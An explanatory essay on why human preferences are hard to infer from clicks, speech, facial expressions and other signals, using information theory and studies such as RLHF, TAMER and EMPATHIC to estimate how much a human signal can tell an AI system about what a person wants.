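# Why Human Preferences Are Hard to Read from Gestures, Speech and Brain Signals, and What This Means for Human Oversight of AI

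## From a person's judgement to a signal an AI can use

Many AI systems learn what to do from the way people react to them. People click on the better of two answers, type a complaint, or push a robot's arm aside. They also frown and sigh, and in some laboratory experiments electrodes record their brain activity while they watch a machine work. Developers use these signals to train AI systems and to monitor systems already in use. For both purposes, they need to know whether the person thinks the machine did well and, more fundamentally, what she cares about. Her body has to express that judgement, a sensor has to record the expression, and a statistical model has to infer the judgement from the recording before a machine can act on it, and the judgement can be distorted or lost at any of these steps.

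*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as one of its running examples. The robot arrives with general skills but still has to learn where its new owners keep things and what they don't want it to do. Suppose such a robot is clearing a kitchen and drops a cracked bowl in the bin. The bowl belonged to the owner's grandmother. The owner, sitting at the table with her phone, looks on and frowns.

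### From the bowl to the robot's next move

The owner first has to notice what happens. If she looks up a second late, she sees a lid closing and never learns which bowl went in. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a system that learns from people's facial reactions. They tested it on observers who only had to watch, but they note that people in ordinary surroundings are often busy with their own tasks.

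Then she makes an *evaluation*, which here means her judgement, at that moment, of how good or bad something is. It depends on more than the act itself. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) draws on studies which found that people reward and punish a robot by how well it does compared with what they expected. An owner whose robot smashed two plates yesterday may feel only mild annoyance today, and that mild reaction doesn't show how much the bowl meant to her.

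Next, she may or may not express her evaluation. She might keep a straight face out of habit. She might even smile, since a smile can mean frustration as well as satisfaction or amusement, as Cui and colleagues note. Her reaction can also lag behind the event or come early, while the robot's arm is still swinging towards the bin. Some spontaneous expressions last less than half a second.

A sensor has to detect whatever part of the judgement the person expresses. At 30 images a second, the rate Cui and colleagues used, a half-second expression appears in at most 15 images, and only if the person is facing the camera. Metz and colleagues call what the interface obtains a "measurement", and its contents depend on the interface's design. For example, a robot with a camera but no microphone does not record a muttered "oh no".

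The decoder is the software that turns the recording into a guess about the evaluation. Cui and colleagues built theirs in two stages. An existing program reduced each video image to the position of the head and the activity of a set of facial muscles. A neural network then took a short run of these measurements, from before and after each event, and estimated the probability of each of three possible rewards. The researchers trained the network on data from 17 people who watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers and crash into things, and paid them in proportion to the taxi's earnings. Because the observers' money was at stake, the researchers knew which events they ought to dislike and could match faces to events. This matching, which establishes what evaluation an expression stands for, is called *grounding*. The robot can't ground its owner's expressions in this way, because her pay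 doesn't depend on what happens to her bowls and the robot has no list of what her crockery is worth to her.

The last step is for the robot to act on the guess. Suppose the decoder correctly infers that binning the bowl was bad. The robot can take the bowl out of the bin, but it also needs a rule for the future, and "bad" doesn't specify one. It might stop throwing away bowls, cracked things, or anything from the top shelf. If the owner only wanted her grandmother's bowl back, the robot could end up keeping broken china that she wants thrown away.

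All of this assumes that the frown was about the bowl. It could have been about the clatter of the lid, or a message from her landlord that had just appeared on her phone. If the bowl was the cause, the robot should leave it alone in future. If the noise was the cause, the robot may keep throwing out bowls as long as it closes the lid gently. If the message was the cause, the robot should change nothing. The camera's recording of her face could be identical in all three cases. A sharper camera wouldn't help, because the robot would need information that isn't in her face, such as what was on her phone, the history of the bowl, or what she would answer if the robot asked. Cui and colleagues kept this problem out of their experiment by seating each observer in an isolated room.

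### Signals people send and signals they give off

The frown is *implicit feedback*, a signal that a person gives off without meaning to instruct the system. Cui and colleagues open with the example of people who scowl at robot vacuum cleaners, though presumably few of them expect the machine to respond. *Explicit feedback* is a signal that someone sends to inform or correct the system, such as a rating, a comparison or the instruction "put that back".

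Feedback is explicit if the person intends it as a signal and implicit if not, regardless of the body part or medium. A muttered "oh no" is implicit even though it consists of words. A frown becomes explicit when the owner, knowing that the robot watches her face, scowls at it on purpose. Cui and colleagues list among the risks of their method that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may fake reactions to steer it.

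With explicit feedback, the designer and the person can agree beforehand on what each signal means, which is a large advantage. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) told people training a program to play Tetris to press "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval, and to wait until a move was complete before pressing either key. They also warned people training a simulated car not to reward an action they expected before it happened. Designers can't fix the meaning of implicit feedback, such as the movement of the owner's eyebrows, in this way. But explicit feedback takes attention and time, while people produce implicit feedback anyway. Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to provide less information per minute and to be harder to interpret, and they recommend it as a complement to deliberate teaching.

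In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) also distinguish instructive feedback, which conveys what a system should do, from evaluative feedback, which conveys only how well it is doing. "Put the bowl back on the shelf" is instructive, while a frown or a thumbs-down is evaluative. Even if a robot decodes a frown perfectly, it still has to work out where the bowl should have gone.

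### Evaluation, preference and value

The owner's evaluation was that binning the bowl was bad. A *preference* ranks one option above another, and she would rather have the bowl on the shelf than in the bin. An evaluation doesn't determine every preference. She may dislike seeing the bowl in the bin but dislike it even more when the robot leaves broken things lying about, and one frown doesn't show which she dislikes more.

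A *value* is what she would judge to be good if she were informed and had thought it over. Suppose the old glaze contains lead, which gets into the food through the crack, and she doesn't know this. If she did, she might want the bowl out of the kitchen despite its connection to her grandmother, because her children eat from it. Her evaluation and her preference would both be real, but a robot that read them without error would still act against what she values.

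There may also be no finished answer for the robot to find. Metz and colleagues concede in a footnote that a true reward function, meaning a formula that gives the correct score for every action, may not exist where people judge by subjective and perhaps inconsistent preferences. They give taste as an example, and sentimental attachment to crockery seems to be another.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

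In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how well a kitchen has been cleared, and a person can't score every action by hand because such systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

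*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) gets round this with a second piece of software, called a *reward model*. People judge a small sample of the system's behaviour, and the reward model learns from those judgements to predict how highly people would rate any behaviour, including behaviour no one has looked at. The system then trains using the reward model's predictions for as long as needed.

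*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a system can learn from a person's comparisons with little human effort. Software picked pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, from the system's recent behaviour. A person chose the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare, in which case the pair was not used. While the system went on practising, the software adjusted the reward model to fit the answers and supplied new clips. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and saw less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which the researchers had no reward formula, from 900 answers collected in under an hour. The researchers asked for comparisons because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores.

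But the system maximises a prediction, which can be wrong. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, using computer-generated answers instead of human ones. On the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. This happened because the early clips had taught the reward model only part of what counts as playing well.

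In 2009 Knox and Stone presented TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which people watch a program play and press one of two keys. The program fits a model of the trainer's key presses and picks the action it predicts the trainer will reward most. Nine people trained Tetris players this way, and by the third game the programs cleared 65.89 lines on average. The self-taught programs in the comparison took far longer to learn to play, but some cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine trainers each gave 15 minutes of live feedback on a bowling video game, and every resulting program matched or beat its trainer. The same year, Christiano and colleagues moved from key presses to comparisons. Today's chat models learn partly from comparisons of written answers. Some of these come from ordinary users, to whom ChatGPT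 has shown two answers side by side. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers train these models, reports that almost everyone reduces the judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer. Developers use preferences where there is no right answer, as with the tone of a reply, whereas a program can check the result of a maths problem.

### The comparison model

To learn from choices, a reward model needs an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

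P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two options for this person, and b is her consistency, or how reliably she picks the option with the higher reward. Suppose A is a clip in which the robot puts the bowl back on the shelf, with reward 3, and B is the clip with the bin, with reward 1. If b is 1, the exponent is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the owner picks the shelf with probability 1/1.135, or about 0.88. If b is 0, she picks each clip with probability 0.5. If b is 3, she picks the shelf more than 99 times in 100.

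Christiano and colleagues leave out b, which is the same as setting it to 1, and assume that one answer in ten is random, to allow for carelessness. The random answers lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.84 and keep it from rising above 0.95, however far apart the two clips are.

A robot has to use the formula in reverse, to infer the rewards from the choices it observes. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, one with the rewards above and one with the two numbers swapped, and takes b to be 1. After the owner picks the shelf once, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second, independent choice of the shelf raises it to 0.98. Large reward models follow the same logic more loosely, adjusting their reward estimates until the choices people made are probable under them.

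The weakness is in b, which represents every departure from the person's true ranking as a random error. Random errors average out as answers accumulate, but Lindner and El-Assady object that people also err in a consistent direction, and that the way they give feedback varies with their personality, the setting and their state on the day. If the owner always gives too much weight to the last moment of a clip, then over a thousand answers the robot will learn that habit along with her preferences and become more certain about both.

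A frown fits the formula even less well, because the owner wasn't comparing anything. Jeon and colleagues get around this by treating the behaviour as a choice among unstated options. They interpret a punishment as a sign that the person prefers what she expected to what she got. On this reading, the frown means the owner preferred whatever she thought the robot was going to do with the bowl, and the robot has to guess what that was.

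### Training a system and supervising one

The same signal can be used to supervise a robot and to train it, as the off switch shows. Suppose the owner presses the switch while the bowl is still over the bin. The robot stops, and the bowl is safe. This is supervision because she intervenes in an action under way, much as she would if the robot had to ask for approval first. Jeon and colleagues argue that the robot should also use the event as training. She could have let it carry on and chose not to, so stopping must have had the higher reward, and the robot should lower its estimate of the reward for what it was about to do.

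Training and supervision require different things from a signal. Training can tolerate a fair amount of error because it pools hundreds or thousands of answers, and Christiano and colleagues' formula allows for some answers being random. Training can also tolerate delay. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that a trainer's key press arrived between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the behaviour that prompted it. By then the car had taken up to four more actions, so they spread the credit or blame over the last few. Spreading credit or blame doesn't help in supervision, because a late signal can't prevent a mistake. The decoder that Cui and colleagues built would register a reaction to the bowl going into the bin only once the bowl was there, because it needs images from after an event to interpret the face.

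## How much information a human signal can carry

Even if the owner frowns in time to save the bowl, the frown may not help much if it hardly narrows down what the owner thinks. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure how much a signal narrows this down. It also shows that there is a limit to how much any decoder can learn from a click, a word or a facial expression, however good the software is.

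### Entropy, mutual information and bandwidth

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a person may give any of several answers, with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

One bit is the uncertainty in a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. With K equally likely answers, the formula gives log2 K bits, the maximum for K answers. So a choice between two clips carries at most 1 bit, and a five-star rating at most log2 5, or about 2.3 bits. Real ratings can carry much less. If 80% of an owner's ratings are five stars and the other four ratings are equally common, the entropy drops to about 1.1 bits, because the robot could usually have guessed the rating.

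A signal can be full of variation and still reveal nothing about the person's judgement. *Mutual information* is the uncertainty about the thing one wants to know, X, minus the uncertainty that remains on average after seeing the signal, Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The robot that gave equal probability to two hypotheses about its owner's rewards had 1 bit of uncertainty. When she picked the shelf, the probability of the first hypothesis rose to 0.88, which left 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so her choice supplied 0.47 bits. A video of her face might take up millions of bits on a disk, but if her face looks the same whether the bowl, the lid or the phone annoyed her, the mutual information between the video and the cause of her annoyance is zero.

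Mistakes use up information too. If a person gives the wrong answer to a two-way question with probability e, each answer carries at most 1 − h(e) bits, where

h(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

is the *binary entropy*. For someone who is right 75% of the time, h(0.25) is 0.81, so a comparison carries about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what a perfect one carries. At 90% it carries 0.53 bits, and at 50% nothing.

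*Bandwidth* is the information a channel can carry per second. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people took three to five seconds over each comparison, so they supplied at most 0.2 to 0.33 bits per second. They presumably spent much of that time watching the clips. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work that people share with AI agents, uses separate rates for the two directions, because speaking or typing limits how fast a person can send information, while reading, listening and looking limit how fast they can take it in. If the owner has to take in 100 useful bits at 30 bits per second before sending a one-bit verdict at 10 bits per second, looking takes her more than three seconds and answering takes a tenth of a second.

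### Ranking 20 features

Suppose the robot needs to learn how its owner ranks 20 features of its work by importance, such as speed, quiet, hygiene and care with old things. There are 20!, or about 2.4 billion billion, possible orders. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log2(20!), or about 61.1, bits. A perfect comparison supplies at most one bit, so the owner has to answer at least 62. If she is right only 75% of the time, each answer supplies at most about 0.189 bits, and the robot needs about 61.1/0.189, or 324, comparisons. At three to five seconds each, these take her 16 to 27 minutes, compared with three to five minutes for 62 perfect comparisons.

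These figures assume that the owner has a complete ranking, without ties, and that it does not change while she answers. They also assume that the robot has her correct error rate and picks its questions perfectly, and that her errors are independent and equally common for every pair.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. To fix the full order, the robot has to ask her to compare each feature with the one just below it, since no other comparison can settle which of the two comes first. These are probably the pairs she finds hardest to tell apart. In the Bradley-Terry model with b set to 1, she is right 75% of the time when the two rewards differ by 1.1. When they differ by only 0.2, she is right 55% of the time, and her answer carries about 0.007 bits. So 324 is far too low for rankings with close neighbours.

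However, the robot may not need the full order. There are 6,840 possible ordered lists of her top three features, so identifying the right one takes 12.7 bits, which requires at least 13 perfect comparisons or about 68 at 75% accuracy. And for some decisions even the full order isn't enough. From it, the robot would know that she cares more about quiet than about speed, but not how much longer she would wait for a quieter robot.

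Asking more questions makes up for independent errors, but not for a headache that makes her put quiet above everything else all afternoon. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this kind of loss mathematically. In the model, a person compresses what she wants into an internal judgement, then expresses that judgement as a signal. The signal can't carry more information about what she wants than either step lets through. Cao applies Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If there are M equally likely targets and the signal carries C bits, the learner picks the wrong target with a probability of at least 1 − (C + 1)/log2 M. With 30 bits about the 20-feature ranking, any method would get the ranking wrong at least 49% of the time.

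Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome the limit. In the owner's case, this applies to information lost while she forms her judgement. If her only errors are in pressing the key, and those errors are independent, more answers do give the robot more information, which is how it gets from 0.19 bits to 61.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, which gives an estimate of how fast a person could supply information if the interface didn't limit her. Their main example is a very fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at 5 characters a word. English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second, equivalent to picking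 one of about 1,000 equally likely strings every second. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter for the task. Pressing a different key counts, while pressing the same key a millisecond later or yawning over the keyboard doesn't. Here is how they arrive at some of their other figures:

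| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choice reactions | information in the choice, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute at 1 bit a character | about 13 |
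| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second at 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | information density times speaking rate | 39 |

The cube and card tasks are included to address the suspicion that slow fingers cause the low rate, since both measure how quickly a person takes in information. The highest rate listed is 30 to 50 bits per second, for recognising objects.

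Zheng and Meister estimate the rate for top Tetris players at about 7 bits per second, based on 36 possible placements per piece and three to four pieces a second. Those figures actually give 16 to 21 bits per second, because a choice among 36 equally likely placements is 5.2 bits. The error does little to weaken their main argument, which is about the gap between 10 bits per second and the roughly one billion that the senses take in.

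Speech is in the table at 39 bits per second, but the method used for typing puts it at 13. The figures differ because they account for different amounts of the listener's ability to predict what comes next. Suppose the owner says "put the bowl back on the shelf". To someone who heard only the last word, it could have been any of thousands of words, so hearing it would resolve a lot of uncertainty. Someone who heard the rest of the sentence first might have given "shelf" a probability of one half, in which case the word carries one bit. The 39 comes from a comparison of speech recordings that, as Zheng and Meister note, leaves out much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper on comparing human speech with animal communication, cites the same 39 for speech sounds and a separate estimate of about 13 for words. The lower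 figure is the better measure of how much a listener learns from a speaker.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals with which people stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for a low rate convincing for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025, he and Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

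The objection is about what to count, and Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, illustrates it with a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver decides a few times a second which face to turn. Placing the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch don't add to the 10 bits per second, because they carry out a choice the solver has already made. Jiang also points out that every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist behind those actions, and how fast it would be is an open question. Zheng and Meister think people only feel as if they have such a stream, and they use their figure to argue against Elon Musk's claim that fingers are too slow a link to AI.

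None of these figures measures how fast people communicate evaluations, such as what a robot's owner thinks of its work. Every task in the table has a correct result, which Zheng and Meister rely on to separate signal from noise. Nobody has a correct answer for how much the owner minds about the bowl. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, come a little closer to deliberate judgement, though their task also had right answers. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how briefly people saw them, and from the accuracy of the responses they estimated that people can select and prioritise information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

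At 10 bits per second, the owner could send her 61-bit ranking in six seconds. A memory champion can memorize the order of a deck of cards, which holds almost four times as much information, in about thirteen seconds. Unlike the champion, who memorizes an existing order, the owner would first have to work hers out, and typing speed doesn't measure how long that takes.

### What the machine already knows

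The main reply to all this is that a slow channel matters only in proportion to how much the machine still has to learn. The typing calculation shows how prior knowledge reduces that amount. The same typed letter carries 4.7 bits to a reader who knows nothing about English and treats all 26 letters as equally likely, but only about 1 bit to a reader who knows English well, because that reader's knowledge supplies the rest.

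The same holds for the 20 features. Suppose the robot has learned from other households that nearly all owners have one of 1,000 rankings, each equally common. It then needs 10 bits instead of 61. If its questions can split the remaining rankings evenly, 10 perfect comparisons are enough, and at 75% accuracy the minimum number of comparisons falls from 324 to about 53.

Jiang observes that a short sentence can convey a great deal because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so the words only have to point to something in that shared context. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person who steers a robotic exoskeleton by voice. If the machine predicts her most likely requests, she can get a drink by saying "Siri: sip beer". She doesn't have to describe how to move the arm or tilt the glass, because the machine already has that information.

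*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, a robotics paper by Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes a robot that learns from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The researchers used remarks because a choice between two options carries at most one bit and leaves out the person's reasons. The robot had to be able to connect remarks to movements, so before it learned any user's preferences, they trained it on pairs of movements, each with a phrase describing how the second differed from the first. They also started from T5, a language model already trained on text, because training one from scratch would have required a "prohibitively large and diverse dataset".

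The robot learned nothing about what anyone likes from this preparation. In the training data, "move faster" meant only that one movement was faster than the other, even if a user would have preferred the slower one. Because the robot had learned about language and movement in advance, it only had to learn the user's preferences from her. This is good evidence that pretraining can reduce how much a robot must learn from its user, but it doesn't show how many fewer answers she has to give. The reduction may be much larger for large language models, which were trained on far more text about what people want. Measuring it would require counting how many answers the same task needs with and without pretraining.

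Prior knowledge can also be wrong about a particular person. Suppose the robot has seen so many owners throw out cracked bowls that it is 99% sure this one would too, but she wants to keep hers. If her answers are right 75% of the time, each answer in favour of keeping the bowl triples the odds that she wants it, but those odds start at 99 to 1 against. She has to answer "keep it" five more times than "bin it" to bring the robot's estimate above 50%, whereas a robot that started at 50% would need only one "keep it" answer.

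### Choosing what to ask

A machine can also manage with fewer answers if it asks better questions. Suppose the owner wants to keep one of eight bowls, and the robot has no information about which one. If it points at a bowl and asks "this one?", the answer is "yes" with a probability of one in eight and carries 0.54 bits on average. If it asks whether the bowl is among the four on the left, the answer carries one bit. Halving the set each time finds the bowl in three questions, while pointing at the bowls one by one takes 4.4 on average.

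The general rule is to pick the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the mutual information between the answer and whatever the robot wants to learn:

expected gain = H(answer) − H(answer | what the person prefers)

The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the person, given her preferences, would answer reliably. If the robot already knows that she likes two clips equally, it can't predict which one she will pick, but her choice will be random and the robot will learn nothing from it. If it knows that she strongly prefers one clip but not which one, it still can't predict her answer, but the answer will give it almost one bit of information.

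The robot can rank the 20 features with far fewer comparisons if it chooses them well. Merge insertion, a sorting method that picks each comparison based on earlier answers, never needs more than 62 perfect comparisons. A robot that drew pairs at random without repeating any would need about 181 of the 190 possible pairs on average, because it has to compare all 19 pairs of features that are adjacent in the ranking. A comparison gives at most one bit, so no method can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 62 unless the robot knows something about the ranking beforehand.

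Hirota and colleagues tested question selection with people and a real robot. The robot kept a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updated it after every remark. It then showed the user the movement it predicted would draw the most informative next remark. Users' subjective scores were on average 8.31% higher than when the robot chose movements at random. This gain is modest, and it can't be converted into bits because it is a gain in scores.

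The rule also depends on how well the robot judges its own uncertainty. If the owner is right 75% of the time, the robot with no opinion about cracked bowls can expect to gain 0.19 bits by asking her once. The robot that is 99% sure she wants the bowl thrown out expects only 0.008 bits from the same question. If it ranks its questions by expected gain, it will ask her about something else and throw the bowl out without checking.

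## What faces, gestures and tone of voice reveal

The robot can interpret the words "keep it", even if the owner's answer may be unreliable, but it has no information about what her smile means. The calculations so far assumed a known relationship between a signal and the person's judgement, for instance that she picks the better of two clips 75% of the time. For faces, gestures and tones of voice, someone has to work out that relationship first.

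### Grounding a smile

No expression accompanies the same evaluation every time, so grounding one (establishing what it stands for) comes down to estimating how often a person shows it when she approves and how often when she disapproves. Suppose the owner smiles at 40% of the things she approves of and at 20% of the things she disapproves of, and the robot considers approval and disapproval equally likely. She then smiles 30% of the time overall, and one observation of her face carries

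I = h(0.3) − ½ h(0.4) − ½ h(0.2) ≈ 0.035 bits

A smile raises the probability that she approves from 50% to 67%, and a straight face lowers it to 43%. One comparison from a person who is right 75% of the time provides more than five times as much information as one such observation. The robot would need to observe at least 29 separate reactions to collect a full bit, and multiple video frames of the same smile count as one reaction.

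Even this assumes that the 40% and the 20% are right for this owner. Suppose she tends to smile when something annoys her, so that she smiles at 40% of the things she dislikes and 20% of the things she likes. The robot does something she dislikes 30 times, and she smiles 12 times. Using the original figures, the robot doubles its odds that she approves after each smile and cuts them by a quarter after each straight face. After all 30, it puts the probability that she likes what it is doing at 96%.

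### Why expressions are hard to ground

People often smile when they are frustrated. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) compared acted and natural frustration. They first asked people to recall frustrating situations and express the feeling. Then they frustrated people with a long form that, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Did you know most people smile when they are frustrated?*, lost everything when they pressed "submit". People smiled in 10% of the acted cases but in 90% of the natural ones, even though they reported significant frustration in the latter.

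This is a problem for anyone who trains a decoder on acted expressions, which are tempting to use because they are easy to collect and label. Hoque and colleagues also found them much easier for a computer to classify. Suppose that delighted people smile 90% of the time. In the acted data, whether someone smiles would provide about 0.53 bits of information about whether they are delighted or frustrated. In the natural data it would provide no information, because both groups smile equally often. A decoder that had learned from the actors to treat smiles as delight would misclassify nine out of ten frustrated people as delighted.

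Hoque and colleagues built a system that distinguished frustrated smiles from delighted ones by how they unfolded over time, and Alabama Public Radio reports that it did better than human observers. So some of the ambiguity comes from looking at too little of the face for too short a time, and better software can remove that part.

Other expressions are ambiguous too. *More than just smiling* examined the faces people make for 22 positive emotions. Tenderness and triumph shared a pattern, a smile with wrinkles around the eyes, while five emotions, including admiration, had no specific pattern. An owner who admired the robot's work might therefore show nothing a camera could pick up. People may also clench their fists, furrow their brows or bare their teeth when something good has happened, as footballers do after scoring a goal. *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and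 Negative Contexts* (Song, Curtis and Aragón, 2021) examined how people in South Korea and the United States use and understand such expressions.

It is also hard to tell what a person is reacting to. The owner may have been frowning at the bowl, at the lid or at a thought about her landlord, and timing does little to narrow this down. Cui and colleagues found that their observers' reactions were likely to begin anywhere between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. If a robot does something new every second, a reaction could be to any of about six actions.

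Cui and colleagues cite psychologists who regard facial expressions as tools for managing social situations, so a person may also smile because of who is watching. If the robot was a present from the owner's daughter and she is in the room, the owner may well smile despite losing the bowl.

### Reading the faces of paid observers

In 2020, Cui and colleagues got around some of these obstacles by giving people a financial stake in the outcome. As far as they knew, theirs was the first system that tried to learn from people who hadn't been told to teach or react. Each of the 17 observers received $12 in poker chips and spent $4 per round to lease a simulated taxi for three rounds. The taxi earned $6 for every passenger it picked up and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers let observers choose among taxis that differed only in appearance, hoping this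 would make them more invested. They told the observers that they were recording reactions for research but did not explain the purpose further.

To provoke reactions, the researchers made the taxi drive badly. It picked one of three plans at random, to drive toward passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and occasionally switched plans partway through.

Before training any software, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched one recording of every observer's face next to a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what the objects were. They had to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst based on the faces. They scored the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guesses. The authors averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The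 best author averaged 0.57 and was the only one significantly above chance. Another scored −0.18, slightly worse than guessing.

The authors also noted which expressions had helped them, and two of them marked these in the videos. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, usually about a second and a half after the event. Smiles were among the most common expressions but had no strong link with gains or losses, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. The faces gave some indication of whether an event was good or bad, but very little of how bad it was, since reactions to the $1 loss and the $5 loss looked very similar.

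The trained decoder ranked the objects significantly better than chance on rounds it had not been trained on. It generally did badly on the observers whom the authors had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people's faces revealed little to anyone.

In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that changed its driving according to their reactions. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven, the ranking that the decoder finally rated most likely would lead to the best driving, though it rated passengers as almost certain to come first in only three. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran the sessions at home with unpaid friends. It is mildly encouraging that the system worked without payment, but people may watch a friend's experiment more closely than they would watch a household robot, such as a vacuum cleaner.

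The last test used a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers watched it and again earned or lost money. For each of eight arm movements, the researchers averaged the decoder's scores across everyone who had seen it. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one. This is good evidence that reactions to one task can help interpret reactions to another. But the researchers averaged scores across many people, and the decoder had trained on these same people, so the result doesn't show that a robot could do this with a single stranger.

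All three tests were easier than inferring an owner's preferences in a kitchen. There were only six ways to rank the three objects, so the decoder needed at most 2.6 bits of information, compared with 61 for the owner's ranking of 20 features. It also had to interpret faces only when the taxi had hit or picked up something. When Cui and colleagues tried to predict from the faces how good each of the taxi's moves was, their models did no better than always guessing the average.

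The observers' reactions could be linked to their preferences mainly because they were paid and sat in an isolated room. Most were computer science students, and their average age was 20. The experiment does not show whether a decoder can work on people who are busy with something else or who care about something other than a payment.

### Asking people to teach with their faces

Another approach is to ask people to make faces at the machine on purpose. The first researchers to try this simplified the task for the software. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes two of these early systems. One relied on nine stickers on the user's face, and the other was taught to choose a grip by a single, well-trained user. Both converted expressions into rewards by a fixed rule.

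Li and colleagues studied 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. The visitors trained a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, while a camera filmed them. The researchers falsely told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the program. Some visitors saw a leaderboard that compared their program with those of the relatives or friends training next to them.

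After excluding 63 people, many of whom had misunderstood the task, the researchers trained a neural network to identify from two seconds of video which key a person was pressing. They tested it only on people who weren't in the training data. The last column below converts its accuracy into bits, assuming for simplicity that approval and disapproval were equally common and equally likely to be misclassified.

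| What visitors experienced | Accuracy | Bits per key press |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% | 0.08 |
| Told that their faces counted | 70% | 0.12 |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 0.16 |
| Both | 78% | 0.24 |

People who believed the program was watching them moved their mouths more, and Li and colleagues think they were exaggerating. But the leaderboard alone raised accuracy more than the instruction did, even though it gave people no reason to exaggerate their expressions for the program. Competition seems to be enough to make people's faces easier to read.

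A decoder can guess well above chance and still be nearly useless for training. The researchers then replayed the recorded sessions and trained the program with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the first three groups, the program learned little more than it did from random feedback. In the fourth, it reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 when the guesses were always right.

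Even these results overstate how well the method works, because the key presses marked which moments the network should analyze. Without them, a robot would have to work out which moments of a long video showed the trainer's judgment. Li and colleagues decided against a live test, partly because a trainer may smile for reasons unrelated to the program.

Deliberate gestures are easier to interpret because people can agree on their meanings beforehand. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024), a survey of ways to teach AI systems, mentions a wheelchair controller that learned from gestured commands. The survey classifies this as implicit feedback because gestures come naturally, but a gesture meant as a command is explicit in the sense used here.

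### Learning from what people do

People who work alongside a robot also show what they want by how they do their own part of the task. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* with a robot that handed people pizza ingredients. The people assembled the pizzas and could press one of two buttons to tell the robot whether its last action was acceptable. They had preferences about the order of the ingredients and how many could be on the table at once.

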